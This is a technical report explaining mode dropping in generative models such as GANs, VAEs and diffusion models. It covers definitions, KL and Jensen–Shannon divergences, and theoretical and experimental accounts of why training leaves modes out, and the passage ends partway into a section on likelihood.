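# Mode Dropping in Generative Models: Causes, Detection and the Cost in Coverage

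## What mode dropping is and which models it affects

Mode dropping is a failure of generative models, programs that learn from a collection of examples and produce new ones like them. A model drops a mode when it almost never produces some kind of example that is common in its data. In 2008, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Iain Murray noted that Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative model, might fail this way. The problem became notorious in generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators introduced in 2014, and researchers have also found it to varying degrees in other families. The images such a model produces may be very good, and examining them does not reveal which kinds are missing.

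In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) trained several small generators on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 scanned handwritten digits. A sheet of 100 samples from one of them, a generative adversarial network called GAN-50, looks like ordinary handwriting, but 37 of the digits are 1s and only one is a 2. MNIST holds the ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a faithful generator would have made about ten 2s. We can't tell from this sample whether GAN-50 has nearly dropped the 2s or just makes too few, because one 2 in a hundred is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.03% and 5%.

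### What counts as a mode

In work on mode dropping, a mode is a region where the data cluster, such as one digit class, one style of a digit or one kind of object. A missing mode is therefore a missing region of ordinary examples. In statistics, the word also means the point where a probability density is highest, but for images such points can look very different from ordinary examples. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which several diffusion models assign the highest density and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data held no cartoons.

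The data don't determine how finely to divide examples into modes. Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* that "modes" is a vague notion, because the grouping depends on the distance used to cluster the examples. For MNIST, the obvious division is the ten digit classes, but some people write a 2 with a loop at the bottom and others with a sharp corner, and each style is also a cluster. A generator that makes 2s as often as it should, but always with a corner, has dropped the looped style without dropping a digit class. A claim that a model covers all modes therefore means little unless its author states the division. For this reason, Wu and colleagues asked their question separately about the ten classes and about finer variation.

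Zhong and colleagues offer a definition that needs no list of modes. Write $p(x)$ for the probability density of the data at an example $x$, and $g(x)$ for the density that the generator gives it. The generator has complete coverage if

$$g(x) \ge \psi\, p(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

for some reasonably large constant $\psi$ between 0 and 1. With $\psi = 1/4$, for instance, the generator may make any kind of example up to four times too rarely, but no rarer than that. The condition also limits the overall mismatch. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and it equals the integral of $p - g$ over the places where $p$ is larger. There $p - g$ is at most $(1-\psi)\,p$, so the distance is at most $1-\psi$.

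The reverse does not hold, and their example of why is a clear case of mode dropping. Suppose 90% of the data follows a bell curve (a Gaussian with variance 1) centred at 0, and the rest is split equally between two more such curves centred at 10 and −10. If the model is a single bell curve at 0, the total variation distance is only about 0.1. Yet the two side modes, which together hold a tenth of the data, have about a one in a billion chance of appearing in a sample from the model.

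### Dropping and its neighbours

Several other faults look like mode dropping, or lead to it. The table separates them, taking the ten digit classes as the modes.

| Term | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode dropping | Gives a mode almost no probability | A 2 appears once in a million samples |
| Underweighting | Produces a mode, but much less often than the data do | One sample in a hundred is a 2, where the data have one in ten |
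| Within-mode collapse | Produces a mode with too little variety inside it | One sample in ten is a 2, but all the 2s share one slant and one loop |
| Memorisation | Reproduces training examples almost exactly | One sample in ten is a 2, and each is a near copy of a training scan |
| Degradation from training on generated data ("model collapse") | Loses variety from one generation of models to the next | Each new generator makes fewer unusual 2s than the one it learned from |

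Mode dropping and underweighting differ only in degree, and there is no agreed threshold between them. Within-mode collapse also counts as dropping if the modes are defined more finely, for example by treating looped 2s as a separate mode.

Mode dropping is different from memorisation. A program that replayed the whole training set at random would drop no modes, but it would produce nothing new. Wu and colleagues found that GAN-50 scored almost as well on unseen digits as on its training digits throughout training, which counts against memorisation, yet it still missed kinds of digit that were in the training set.

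Model collapse, which is easily confused with mode collapse, happens over a series of models. Each new model is trained on the output of the previous one, and the errors accumulate. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that the rare examples in the tails usually disappear first, and that when the data have several modes, some are dropped or blended. If generated data entirely replace the real data at each generation, theory shows that the variance must collapse, whatever the size of the model. Mode dropping can also occur in a single model trained only on real data.

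Papers use "mode dropping" and "mode collapse" in different senses. In *VEEGAN* (2017), a method for training generative adversarial networks, "mode collapse" means that samples capture only a few of the modes, which is dropping in the table. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) uses "mode drop (or collapse)" as a single term. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), "mode collapse" means a loss of variance inside the modes, which is within-mode collapse in the table. The "mode dropping" test in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) starts with 1,000 samples of each digit and gradually reduces the share of digits 1 to 9 until the set contains only 10,000 zeros. Every step before the last is underweighting in the table. *CADMA* (2026), a set of scores for generated images, differs most from the table. It uses "mode dropping"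 for too few samples in regions that the samples do reach and "mode collapse" for too many samples in one place, and counts regions that the samples miss altogether as neither. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that usage varies. Readers therefore need to check what each paper measured. This report uses the senses in the table.

### How the models make a sample

Most of the image generators discussed here are latent-variable models. They draw a hidden vector $z$, a list of random numbers, from a simple distribution and use a neural network to turn it into an image. They differ in how they transform $z$, in what training adjusts, and in whether we can determine how probable a given image is under the model.

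**Generative adversarial networks (GANs).** Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, set out the sampling procedure in two steps: draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution, then return $G(z)$, the output of a network called the generator. Training brings in a second network, the discriminator $D$, which receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the quantity

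$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

and adjusts the generator to lower it. ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over real images and over draws of $z$.)

None of this requires the probability of any particular image, and a GAN does not supply one. GAN-50 turns 50 numbers into 784 pixel values, so its images lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space. As Wu and colleagues note, the density at any given point is then either zero or infinite. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) describe a more general difficulty in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*. Computing the density would require finding all the hidden vectors whose outputs fall below given values, integrating over them, and differentiating the result with respect to every pixel. They call a model like this *implicit* because it is defined by a sampling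 procedure, whereas a *prescribed* model comes with a formula for the density.

**Moment-matching networks.** Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015), in *Generative Moment Matching Networks*, kept the GAN's generator and did away with the discriminator. Each hidden number comes from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and the network maps the vector to an image. Training lowers the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between real images $x$ and generated images $y$:

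$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg} k(x,x') - 2\operatorname{avg} k(x,y) + \operatorname{avg} k(y,y').$$

The function $k$ measures similarity, and falls from 1 towards 0 as two images move apart. The sum compares the similarity within each set of images, real and generated, with the similarity between the two sets. With a suitable $k$ and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. These networks have no computable density either. They also miss modes. Wu and colleagues found digits, both inside and outside the training set, that neither their GANs nor their moment-matching networks could reproduce. Mode dropping therefore does not require the contest between two networks that is often blamed for it in GANs.

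**Variational autoencoders (VAEs).** A VAE also draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution, but its network, the decoder, outputs a distribution over images, typically a Gaussian centred on a predicted image. The sample is a draw from that distribution. Because the Gaussian spreads some density everywhere, every image has a density under the model:

$$p(x) = \int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The integral is too expensive to compute, so training works with a lower bound. A second network, the encoder $q(z\mid x)$, guesses which hidden vectors could have produced $x$, and

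$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where KL is a measure of mismatch between distributions, defined below. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$, and the second keeps the encoder's guesses close to the distribution from which $z$ comes. A textbook, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), shows that the gap in this inequality is exactly the encoder's error, the mismatch between its guess and the true distribution of $z$ given $x$. A VAE thus has a density that one can bound but not compute outright.

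Most current image generators are **diffusion models**. Sampling starts from pure noise, and a network removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. Training adds noise to real images on a fixed schedule and adjusts the network to undo it. The noisy intermediate images serve as $z$, and training can maximise the same kind of bound as in a VAE.

The density of a diffusion model depends on how one runs it. The usual sampler adds fresh randomness along the way, and nobody can compute its density exactly at a given image. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced a version without the added randomness, the probability flow ODE (an ordinary differential equation that carries noise to image along a fixed path), whose density can be computed at any image. The two versions would have the same distribution if the network had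 learned its task perfectly. Because it has not, their distributions differ, as *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) makes explicit. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that the usual training objective does not guarantee that the ODE version fits the data well. An "exact" likelihood for a diffusion model is therefore exact for the ODE and may not describe images from the random sampler.

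Diffusion models lose modes too, though the clearest evidence concerns what people do to them after the main training. Classifier-free guidance, for example, pushes each image harder towards its text prompt. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) tests it on prompts with two natural outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, using the same 512 starting noises at every guidance strength. In the five prompts shown, which had the largest shifts, stronger guidance moved images towards one of the two outcomes. This establishes that the effect occurs, but not how common it is. Distillation trains a fast "student" to match a slow "teacher" in a few steps. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), every student beat its teacher when each had one attempt at a prompt. When each had up to 256 attempts and only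 the best counted, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of 20 comparisons, as one would expect if the student had a narrower range.

The categories of implicit and prescribed models overlap. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) notes that some models are both, with an explicit density and a simple way to sample. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs observes that one can sometimes build a GAN's generator with an explicit density, though GAN training does not use it. Adding a little Gaussian noise to any GAN's output also gives it a density, and Wu and colleagues did this to score theirs. Language models tuned for conversation also lose variety, but they are a different case because they compute an exact probability for any text.

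### Likelihood and the two divergences

Where a model has a density, the standard score is its held-out log-likelihood: the average log density that it gives to real examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that played no part in training,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{\text{model}}(x_i).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A gain of one nat means the model gives real examples a density about 2.7 times higher, on geometric average. Unlike probabilities, densities can exceed 1, so scores for images are often large positive numbers.

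The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it depends on which of the two comes first. The forward KL averages over the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}\right].$$

The reverse KL averages over the model's own samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{model}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right].$$

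Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, but their values usually differ. Suppose the data are half 1s and half 2s, and a model produces 99% 1s and 1% 2s. Counting only the choice of digit, the forward KL is $0.5\log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.61$ nats, and the reverse KL is $0.99\log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01\log(0.01/0.5) \approx 0.64$ nats.

The forward KL equals the average of $\log p_{\text{data}}$ minus the average of $\log p_{\text{model}}$, and only the second term depends on the model. So the model with the highest expected log-likelihood also has the lowest forward KL, and maximum likelihood training minimises the forward KL as far as the training examples allow.

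### Why looking at samples is not enough

Looking at a page of generated images works fairly well for spotting poor quality, such as a malformed digit, but poorly for spotting a missing mode, because the viewer has to remember what should be there. Li and Malik attribute this difficulty to the limits of human memory, since nobody can hold the variety of a large training set in mind and compare a page of samples against it. Someone found the skew in GAN-50 by counting the digits, which was possible because there are only ten and everyone knows them. No comparable list of modes exists for styles of handwriting, let alone for photographs.

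When a rare mode is missing from a small page of samples, a reader cannot tell whether the model has dropped it or it is absent by chance. With a perfect generator, a mode that holds 10% of the data would be missing from only about three in 100,000 pages of 100 samples, so its absence is evidence that the model has dropped it. But a mode that holds 1% of the data would be missing from 37% of such pages, and one that holds 0.1%, the share of one class among a thousand equal ones, would be missing from 90%.

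Good samples don't show that a model covers all the modes in its data, because it can produce them by keeping to the few modes it handles well. Wu and colleagues could not tell by eye whether GAN-50 or the smaller GAN-10 produced better samples, although the two models' log-likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. Some papers also print the nearest training image beside each sample, but Li and Malik point out that this detects little other than near-exact copies.

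## Why training can leave modes out

Researchers have traced mode dropping to four main causes. The training objective may penalize a missing mode only slightly. In a GAN, the discriminator may be too small to detect what is missing, and the alternating training of two networks may keep the generator moving from mode to mode. A generator also turns similar hidden vectors into similar images, which makes it hard to produce modes that lie far apart. These causes can act together, and none explains every case.

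### What the objective charges for a missing mode

Suppose the data have ten separate modes, each with a tenth of the probability, much like the digit classes in MNIST. If a generator drops one mode and matches the shape of the other nine exactly, each of those nine makes up a ninth of its output.

One data example in ten comes from the missing mode, where the model's density is zero, so the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL counts only the generator's own samples, and none of these come from the missing mode. In the other nine modes the model's density is $(1/9)/(1/10) = 10/9$ times that of the data, so

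$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}) = \log(10/9) \approx 0.105 \text{ nats}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric compromise between the two. It compares each distribution with $m$, an equal mixture of both:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats for distributions that do not overlap. Here $m$ gives the missing mode a probability of 1/20 and each of the others 19/180. The first term is $0.9\log(18/19) + 0.1\log 2 \approx 0.021$ and the second is $\log(20/19) \approx 0.051$. The divergence is half their sum, about 0.036 nats.

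The forward KL is infinite only because the generator never produces samples from the missing mode. If one in a million of its samples came from that mode, the forward KL would be about 1.06 nats, still ten times the reverse KL.

A second generator with the opposite fault would reverse these numbers. It keeps all ten modes in equal shares, but a tenth of its samples are images unlike anything in the data.

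| Generator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten modes, no bad samples | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| All ten modes, 10% bad samples | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 |

The reverse KL is much lower for the generator with the missing mode than for the one with bad samples, so training that minimises it would lead to the first generator. The forward KL ranks the two the other way round, and the JSD is the same for both.

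A perfect generator scores zero on the forward KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), so the choice between them matters when the model cannot match the data. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) tested this by fitting a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. Minimising the forward KL gave a Gaussian that covered all the data but also put a lot of probability where there were no data. Minimising the JSD or the MMD, which moment-matching networks use, gave a Gaussian that fitted one mode well and ignored the rest. Theis and colleagues calculated the JSD from the known density, without a discriminator, and reached the same solution from random starting points. The objective itself therefore caused the model to fit only one mode, though a single Gaussian is a much cruder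 model than a neural network.

### The reverse-KL account of GANs

If the data have density $p$ and the generator has density $g$, the best possible discriminator for the original GAN objective is $D^*(x) = p(x)/(p(x)+g(x))$. With this discriminator, the objective equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD} - 2\log 2$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p$ and $g$. But when the discriminator confidently rejects generated images, the generator gets almost no gradient, which is what training uses to update it. Most people therefore train the generator to lower $-\log D(G(z))$, the non-saturating loss, instead of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$.

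Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what this loss minimises. Writing $\theta$ for the generator's parameters, and using the best discriminator for the current generator, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\nabla_\theta \log D^*(G(z))\big] = \nabla_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}\big].$$

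To see why, split the loss into two parts:

$$-\log D = -\log\frac{D}{1-D} - \log(1-D).$$

For the best discriminator, $D/(1-D)$ equals $p/g$, so the first part averages to the reverse KL. The second part is the original generator loss with its sign reversed, which contributes the $-2\,\mathrm{JSD}$.

Arjovsky and Bottou concluded that the reverse KL explains both why GAN samples look good and why modes are missing, because it penalizes implausible images heavily and absent ones very little. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) had already argued that the reverse KL suits the goal of realistic images, and that changing the ratio of real to generated examples the discriminator receives could move adversarial training towards the reverse KL.

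The two terms add up to $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,\text{data})$, which is never negative and is zero only when the generator matches the data. A perfect generator is therefore still the best one, even though the minus sign in front of the JSD pushes the two distributions apart. The sum is only 0.033 nats for the generator with nine of the ten modes, but it is infinite for a generator that puts any share of its samples where the data have no density.

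*Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) compares the two losses in regions where the data are dense but the generator produces few samples. Such regions are common early in training. Under the non-saturating loss, the weight on such a region falls as the data there become denser. The original loss is therefore better suited to finding missing modes, as long as its gradient has not vanished.

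Li and Malik object that these results assume access to the true data distribution, whereas training uses a finite set of examples. The training set puts all its probability on those examples, but a generator with a continuous density gives them zero probability. The two distributions therefore do not overlap, and the JSD is $\log 2$ for every such generator. The reverse KL is infinite or undefined if the generator can produce an image outside the training set. Neither quantity could guide training. Maximum likelihood, which minimizes the forward KL, avoids this problem because it needs only the model's density at the training examples.

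A related problem arises even with unlimited data. GAN images lie on a thin surface in the space of all images, and real images probably do too. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch. A discriminator can then separate them perfectly, the JSD is $\log 2$, and both KL divergences are infinite, however close the surfaces are. To check this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminators reached 100% accuracy, sometimes within 50 steps, even when the samples looked very good.

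Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to both real and generated images, which makes their densities overlap and the KL divergences between them finite. If the noise is small compared with the gaps between modes, dropping a mode that holds a tenth of the data still raises reverse KL by only about 0.105 nats, and forward KL by far more. The theorem is harder to apply to an actual GAN, whose discriminator is neither perfect nor fully trained before each generator update. The reverse-KL account shows that an idealised GAN loss penalises missing modes only weakly, but it does not establish that this is why a particular GAN lost them.

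### A discriminator of limited size

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, replaced the perfect discriminator with a realistic one. They studied the largest difference that any discriminator with $n$ adjustable parameters can find between two distributions. Take $m$ images at random from the data distribution, and let a generator produce only these, each equally often. If

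$$m \ge \frac{c\, n\, \Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi n/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-n}$, no such discriminator can find a difference greater than $\varepsilon$ between this generator and the full data distribution. Here $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$ limits the size of the loss on any one image. $L$ limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters, and $L_\phi$ how fast the loss changes with that output. The generator comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score although its entire output is a list of $m$ images.

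The proof starts with one fixed discriminator. As in an opinion poll, its average score on $m$ random images is usually close to its average over all the data, and the chance of an error above $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $m\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2$ grows. There are infinitely many possible discriminators, but a tiny change in the parameters barely changes the scores, so a finite list can stand in for all of them. The length of that list grows exponentially with $n$, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Once $m\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2$ is large enough to outweigh the length of the list, it is very unlikely that any discriminator on it is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Showing the discriminator more real images would not help, because the limit comes from its size.

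This measure of distance avoids Li and Malik's objection. Arora and colleagues proved that, with enough training images, a generator that does well against these discriminators on the training set also does well against them on the full distribution. But a small distance no longer guarantees that two distributions are alike.

The theorem applies only to very fine modes, those with a share of the data below roughly $1/m$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives $m$ equal to a hundred million images. That many random images would include every common mode in about the right proportion. If a generator dropped one digit class in ten, a discriminator that recognised that digit would find a difference of 0.1. The theorem therefore does not explain the near absence of 2s from GAN-50. High-dimensional data may have an enormous number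 of very fine modes, since, as Arora and colleagues note, the number of modes can grow exponentially with the dimension.

The theorem also shows only that such a generator exists, and training might never arrive at it. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for signs that it does by training GANs on photographs of celebrities with discriminators of eight different widths, keeping everything else the same. They used the frequency of near-duplicates among each generator's samples to estimate how many distinct faces it could make. The estimate rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This is what one would expect if discriminator size limits variety, although Arora and Zhang describe the test as crude and changed only the width of the networks.

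### Two networks that keep changing

Each update to one network in a GAN changes the loss of the other, so training does not lower one fixed quantity. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator could do best by turning every hidden vector into the single image that the discriminator scores highest. In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) note that the original GAN paper reported a collapse to a few modes when the generator trained for too long between discriminator updates.

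If the discriminator does respond, the generator may switch to other modes without covering them all. Suppose it makes only 1s. The discriminator learns that a 1 is probably fake and a 2 is probably real, so the generator shifts towards 2s. The discriminator must then learn the reverse, and because it no longer receives generated 1s, it gradually forgets what it learned about them. The generator can then return to 1s, and some modes are missing whenever training stops. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* cites earlier work that attributes mode dropping to this kind of forgetting. There may be no point at which the process settles. Arora and colleagues compare it to rock-paper-scissors, where no single move is safe once the opponent knows it, and give examples of small GANs with the same property.

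*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) tested whether randomness in training contributes to mode dropping. GAN training normally has two sources of randomness. Each update uses a small random batch of real images, and the generator receives new hidden vectors every time. The researchers took 12,800 images from each of three collections: house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and faces (FFHQ). They gave the generator 12,800 fixed hidden vectors, one for each real image, and trained it with the non-saturating loss. In early trials, batches of 3,200 performed about as well as using all the images at once, so they used batches of that size to approximate training without randomness. They then restored randomness by using smaller batches or adding noise to the fixed hidden vectors.

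Mode dropping was measured by finding the generated image nearest to each real image. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the two, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | House numbers | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 3,200 | 1.55 | 4.88 | 6.57 |
| Batches of 800 | 3.26 | 8.43 | 10.72 |
| Batches of 200 | 7.84 | 24.71 | 28.38 |
| Batches of 50 | 9.36 | 29.49 | 32.57 |
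| Batches of 3,200, noisy hidden vectors | 7.15 | 32.16 | 33.90 |

With the least randomness, the generator made a close copy of nearly every real image. The researchers suggest that late in training the real and generated distributions differ less than two random batches do, so the discriminator picks up accidental differences between batches. Small batches also leave modes out by chance. A mode with 1% of the data is absent from about 61% of batches of 50 but from almost no batches of 3,200.

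The non-saturating loss stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is good evidence that the objective is not the only cause of mode dropping. It is weaker evidence about ordinary GANs, because the generators with the best coverage had memorised their training images, and the researchers evaluated them only on the hidden vectors used in training. A useful generator must also work on new vectors, and coverage became much worse when the researchers added noise to the training vectors.

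The distances in the table also reflect both missing modes and poor image quality. For the photographs of objects, the average distance in the other direction, from a generated image to the nearest real one, rose from 4.90 to 28.31 as the batches shrank from 3,200 to 50. The evidence of dropping is clearer for the images of house numbers. With batches of 50, the worst-covered 5% of real images were 26 units from the nearest generated image, while the worst 5% of generated images were 19 units from the nearest real one.

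### Crossing the gap between modes

The generator in a GAN is a continuous function, so a small enough change in the hidden vector makes only a small change in the image. The hidden vectors usually come from a normal or uniform distribution, whose range is a single connected region. A continuous function turns a connected region into another connected region, so the images the generator can make are connected too. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) ask in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* whether one could gradually turn a picture of a bird into a picture of a cat without passing through something that is neither. If not, a continuous generator that can make both birds and cats can also make images that are neither.

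In the simplest example from Khayatkhoei and colleagues, the data take only the values −2 and 2, and the hidden number $z$ is uniform between −1 and 1. A generator that outputs −2 at one end of the range and 2 at the other must pass through every value between them. If its output rises steeply from −2 to 2, very few values of $z$ produce these in-between values. The generator can also avoid them by outputting only one of the two data values and dropping the other. Many training methods limit how steep the generator can be to keep training stable, which makes the steep rise harder to learn. Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that a generator may then leave out some modes because covering them would produce too many bad images.

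Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, put numbers on this trade-off. They describe steepness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible ratio of the change in the output to the change in the hidden vector. Suppose that two separate modes lie a distance $d$ apart and hold shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ of the data, with $\lambda$ at least one half. For any generator with constant $L$, the total variation distance from the data is at least

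$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda) + \frac{d}{2L}\right) - \lambda,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The proof rests on a fact about normal distributions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality: any boundary that divides the hidden space into two parts of given probability must pass through a certain minimum of probability. The generator can stretch a strip along that boundary by at most a factor of $L$, so some of that probability must end up in the gap.

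If a large mode holds 90% of the data and a small one holds 10%, the distance is at least 0.063 when $L = d$ and at least 0.089 when $L = d/2$. As $L$ gets smaller, this minimum approaches 0.1, which is exactly the distance for a generator that drops the small mode and matches the large one perfectly. So when the modes are far apart compared with the steepness available, dropping the rare one is close to the best that any generator can do.

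For two equal Gaussian modes with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance $s$ apart, Salmona and colleagues proved that an exact match requires a steepness $L$ of at least $e^{s^2/8}$. This bound is about 90 for $s = 6$, about 270,000 for $s = 10$, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for $s = 20$.

A bound derived by Tanielian and colleagues implies that if a generator samples equally from two separate modes of equal size, at most about 64% of its samples can look like real data when $L = d$, and at most about 96% when $L = 10d$. If the modes divide the hidden space into equal parts, the share of realistic samples must fall towards zero as the number of modes grows, for any fixed steepness and recall. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that when programs learn to control robots by copying demonstrations,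 a generator with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated actions.

These bounds assume a maximum steepness for the whole generator. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and proves that a region of low probability between two modes forces any map from a Gaussian to the data to have large derivatives, whatever the design of the network. In one of the paper's examples, a normalizing flow (a generator built from reversible steps) completely missed one of two Gaussian modes. It captured both once a known change of coordinates did part of the stretching. That remedy requires a formula for the target density, which we don't have for data such as photographs.

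In experiments, generators with limited steepness have sometimes dropped modes and sometimes produced poor samples instead. Salmona and colleagues trained a GAN on a mixture of two Gaussians in one dimension. When they limited the generator's Lipschitz constant to 1, it concentrated on one mode instead of filling the gap between the two. When they allowed more steepness, it produced both modes but was more likely to collapse in training. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a GAN on 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms, and it produced both, along with images that combined a face and a bedroom. On MNIST, the JSD between the digit proportions in the same type of GAN's samples and those in the data was 0.0013. A missing digit would have given about 0.036, so this GAN had not dropped a class.

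Nobody knows how far this argument applies to photographs, because their modes may not be separate. Salmona and colleagues suggest that generators may do well on collections of faces because faces form a single mode, or modes with no clear gaps. In their tests, all the models did better on real images of the digits 3 and 7 than on an artificial mixture with wider gaps between modes.

### VAEs and diffusion models

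VAEs and diffusion models train on a bound on the log-likelihood, or something close to it, so their objective is closer to the forward KL than to the reverse KL. A model that is too simple for its data then tends to spread its probability out, which contributes to blurry samples in VAEs. The reverse KL therefore doesn't explain the modes these models miss, at least in the main training. Nor do a discriminator's size or alternating updates, because these models usually train without a discriminator. The reverse KL can still matter when people distil a diffusion model into a faster one.

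The gap between modes is a problem for VAEs too, because the decoder is continuous and the hidden vectors come from a single Gaussian. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) notes that the hidden vectors for separate groups of data must have a boundary region between them. In Salmona and colleagues' one-dimensional test, with modes at −10 and 10, the VAE produced both modes but also many samples in between. A GAN with the same generator design produced fewer samples in between but missed parts of the data. The GAN had learned a much steeper function, possibly because VAE training indirectly penalises steep decoders.

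VAEs can also lose modes because the KL term in their training bound limits how much information the hidden vector carries about each example. Datres and colleagues studied this in VAEs that imitate a demonstrator who has several valid actions to choose from. To recover which of $K$ equally common actions the demonstrator took, the hidden vector must carry at least $\log K$ nats of information, or about 2.3 nats for ten actions. If the KL term has weight $\beta$, the information is at most $C/\beta$ for some constant $C$, so above a certain weight the VAE cannot distinguish all the actions. A decoder that minimises squared error will then tend to output their average, which may not be a valid action. A smaller weight preserves the modes, but the distribution that supplies hidden vectors for new samples may then fail to cover the regions that the encoder used for some of them.

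Diffusion models also have trouble with the gap between modes. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) points out that the probability flow ODE is continuous and reversible, so it cannot split one cloud of noise into two and must leave thin bridges between the modes. The analysis by Tam and colleagues also covers diffusion models that sample in a finite number of steps. But a diffusion model applies its network many times, and the stretching from each step multiplies. Seventy-three steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 2 can together reach the factor of $5 \times 10^{21}$ required for two modes 20 standard deviations apart. This probably explains why the diffusion model of Salmona and colleagues put fewer samples between the modes than their GAN did, although its network was less steep.

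Salmona and colleagues trained the same diffusion model on noisy copies of one 3 and one 7, and then on all the 3s and 7s in MNIST. Both times it kept the two digits apart but produced them in the wrong ratio. A diffusion network in effect learns the slope of the log density. Inside an isolated mode, that slope does not depend on the mode's share of the data, because multiplying the density by a constant does not change the slope of its logarithm. The model has to learn the proportions from the noisier stages, where the modes overlap, and errors there can leave a mode underweighted even when every sample from it looks right.

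## What a likelihood score says about missing modes

Because held-out log-likelihood averages over real examples, a missing mode lowers it even though nothing from that mode turns up among the samples. Likelihood therefore looks like the obvious test for mode dropping. Suppose for now that we can compute the density exactly. (GANs have none, and estimating a score for them adds errors of its own.)

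### Absence and underweighting

Li and Malik argue that maximum likelihood training effectively rules out mode dropping. The likelihood of a training set is the product of the densities at its examples, so a single density close to zero brings the product close to zero. Training must therefore give every example a reasonable density, which in their view guarantees full recall. Models trained this way would differ only in how realistic their samples are, so one could rank them by looking at their samples.

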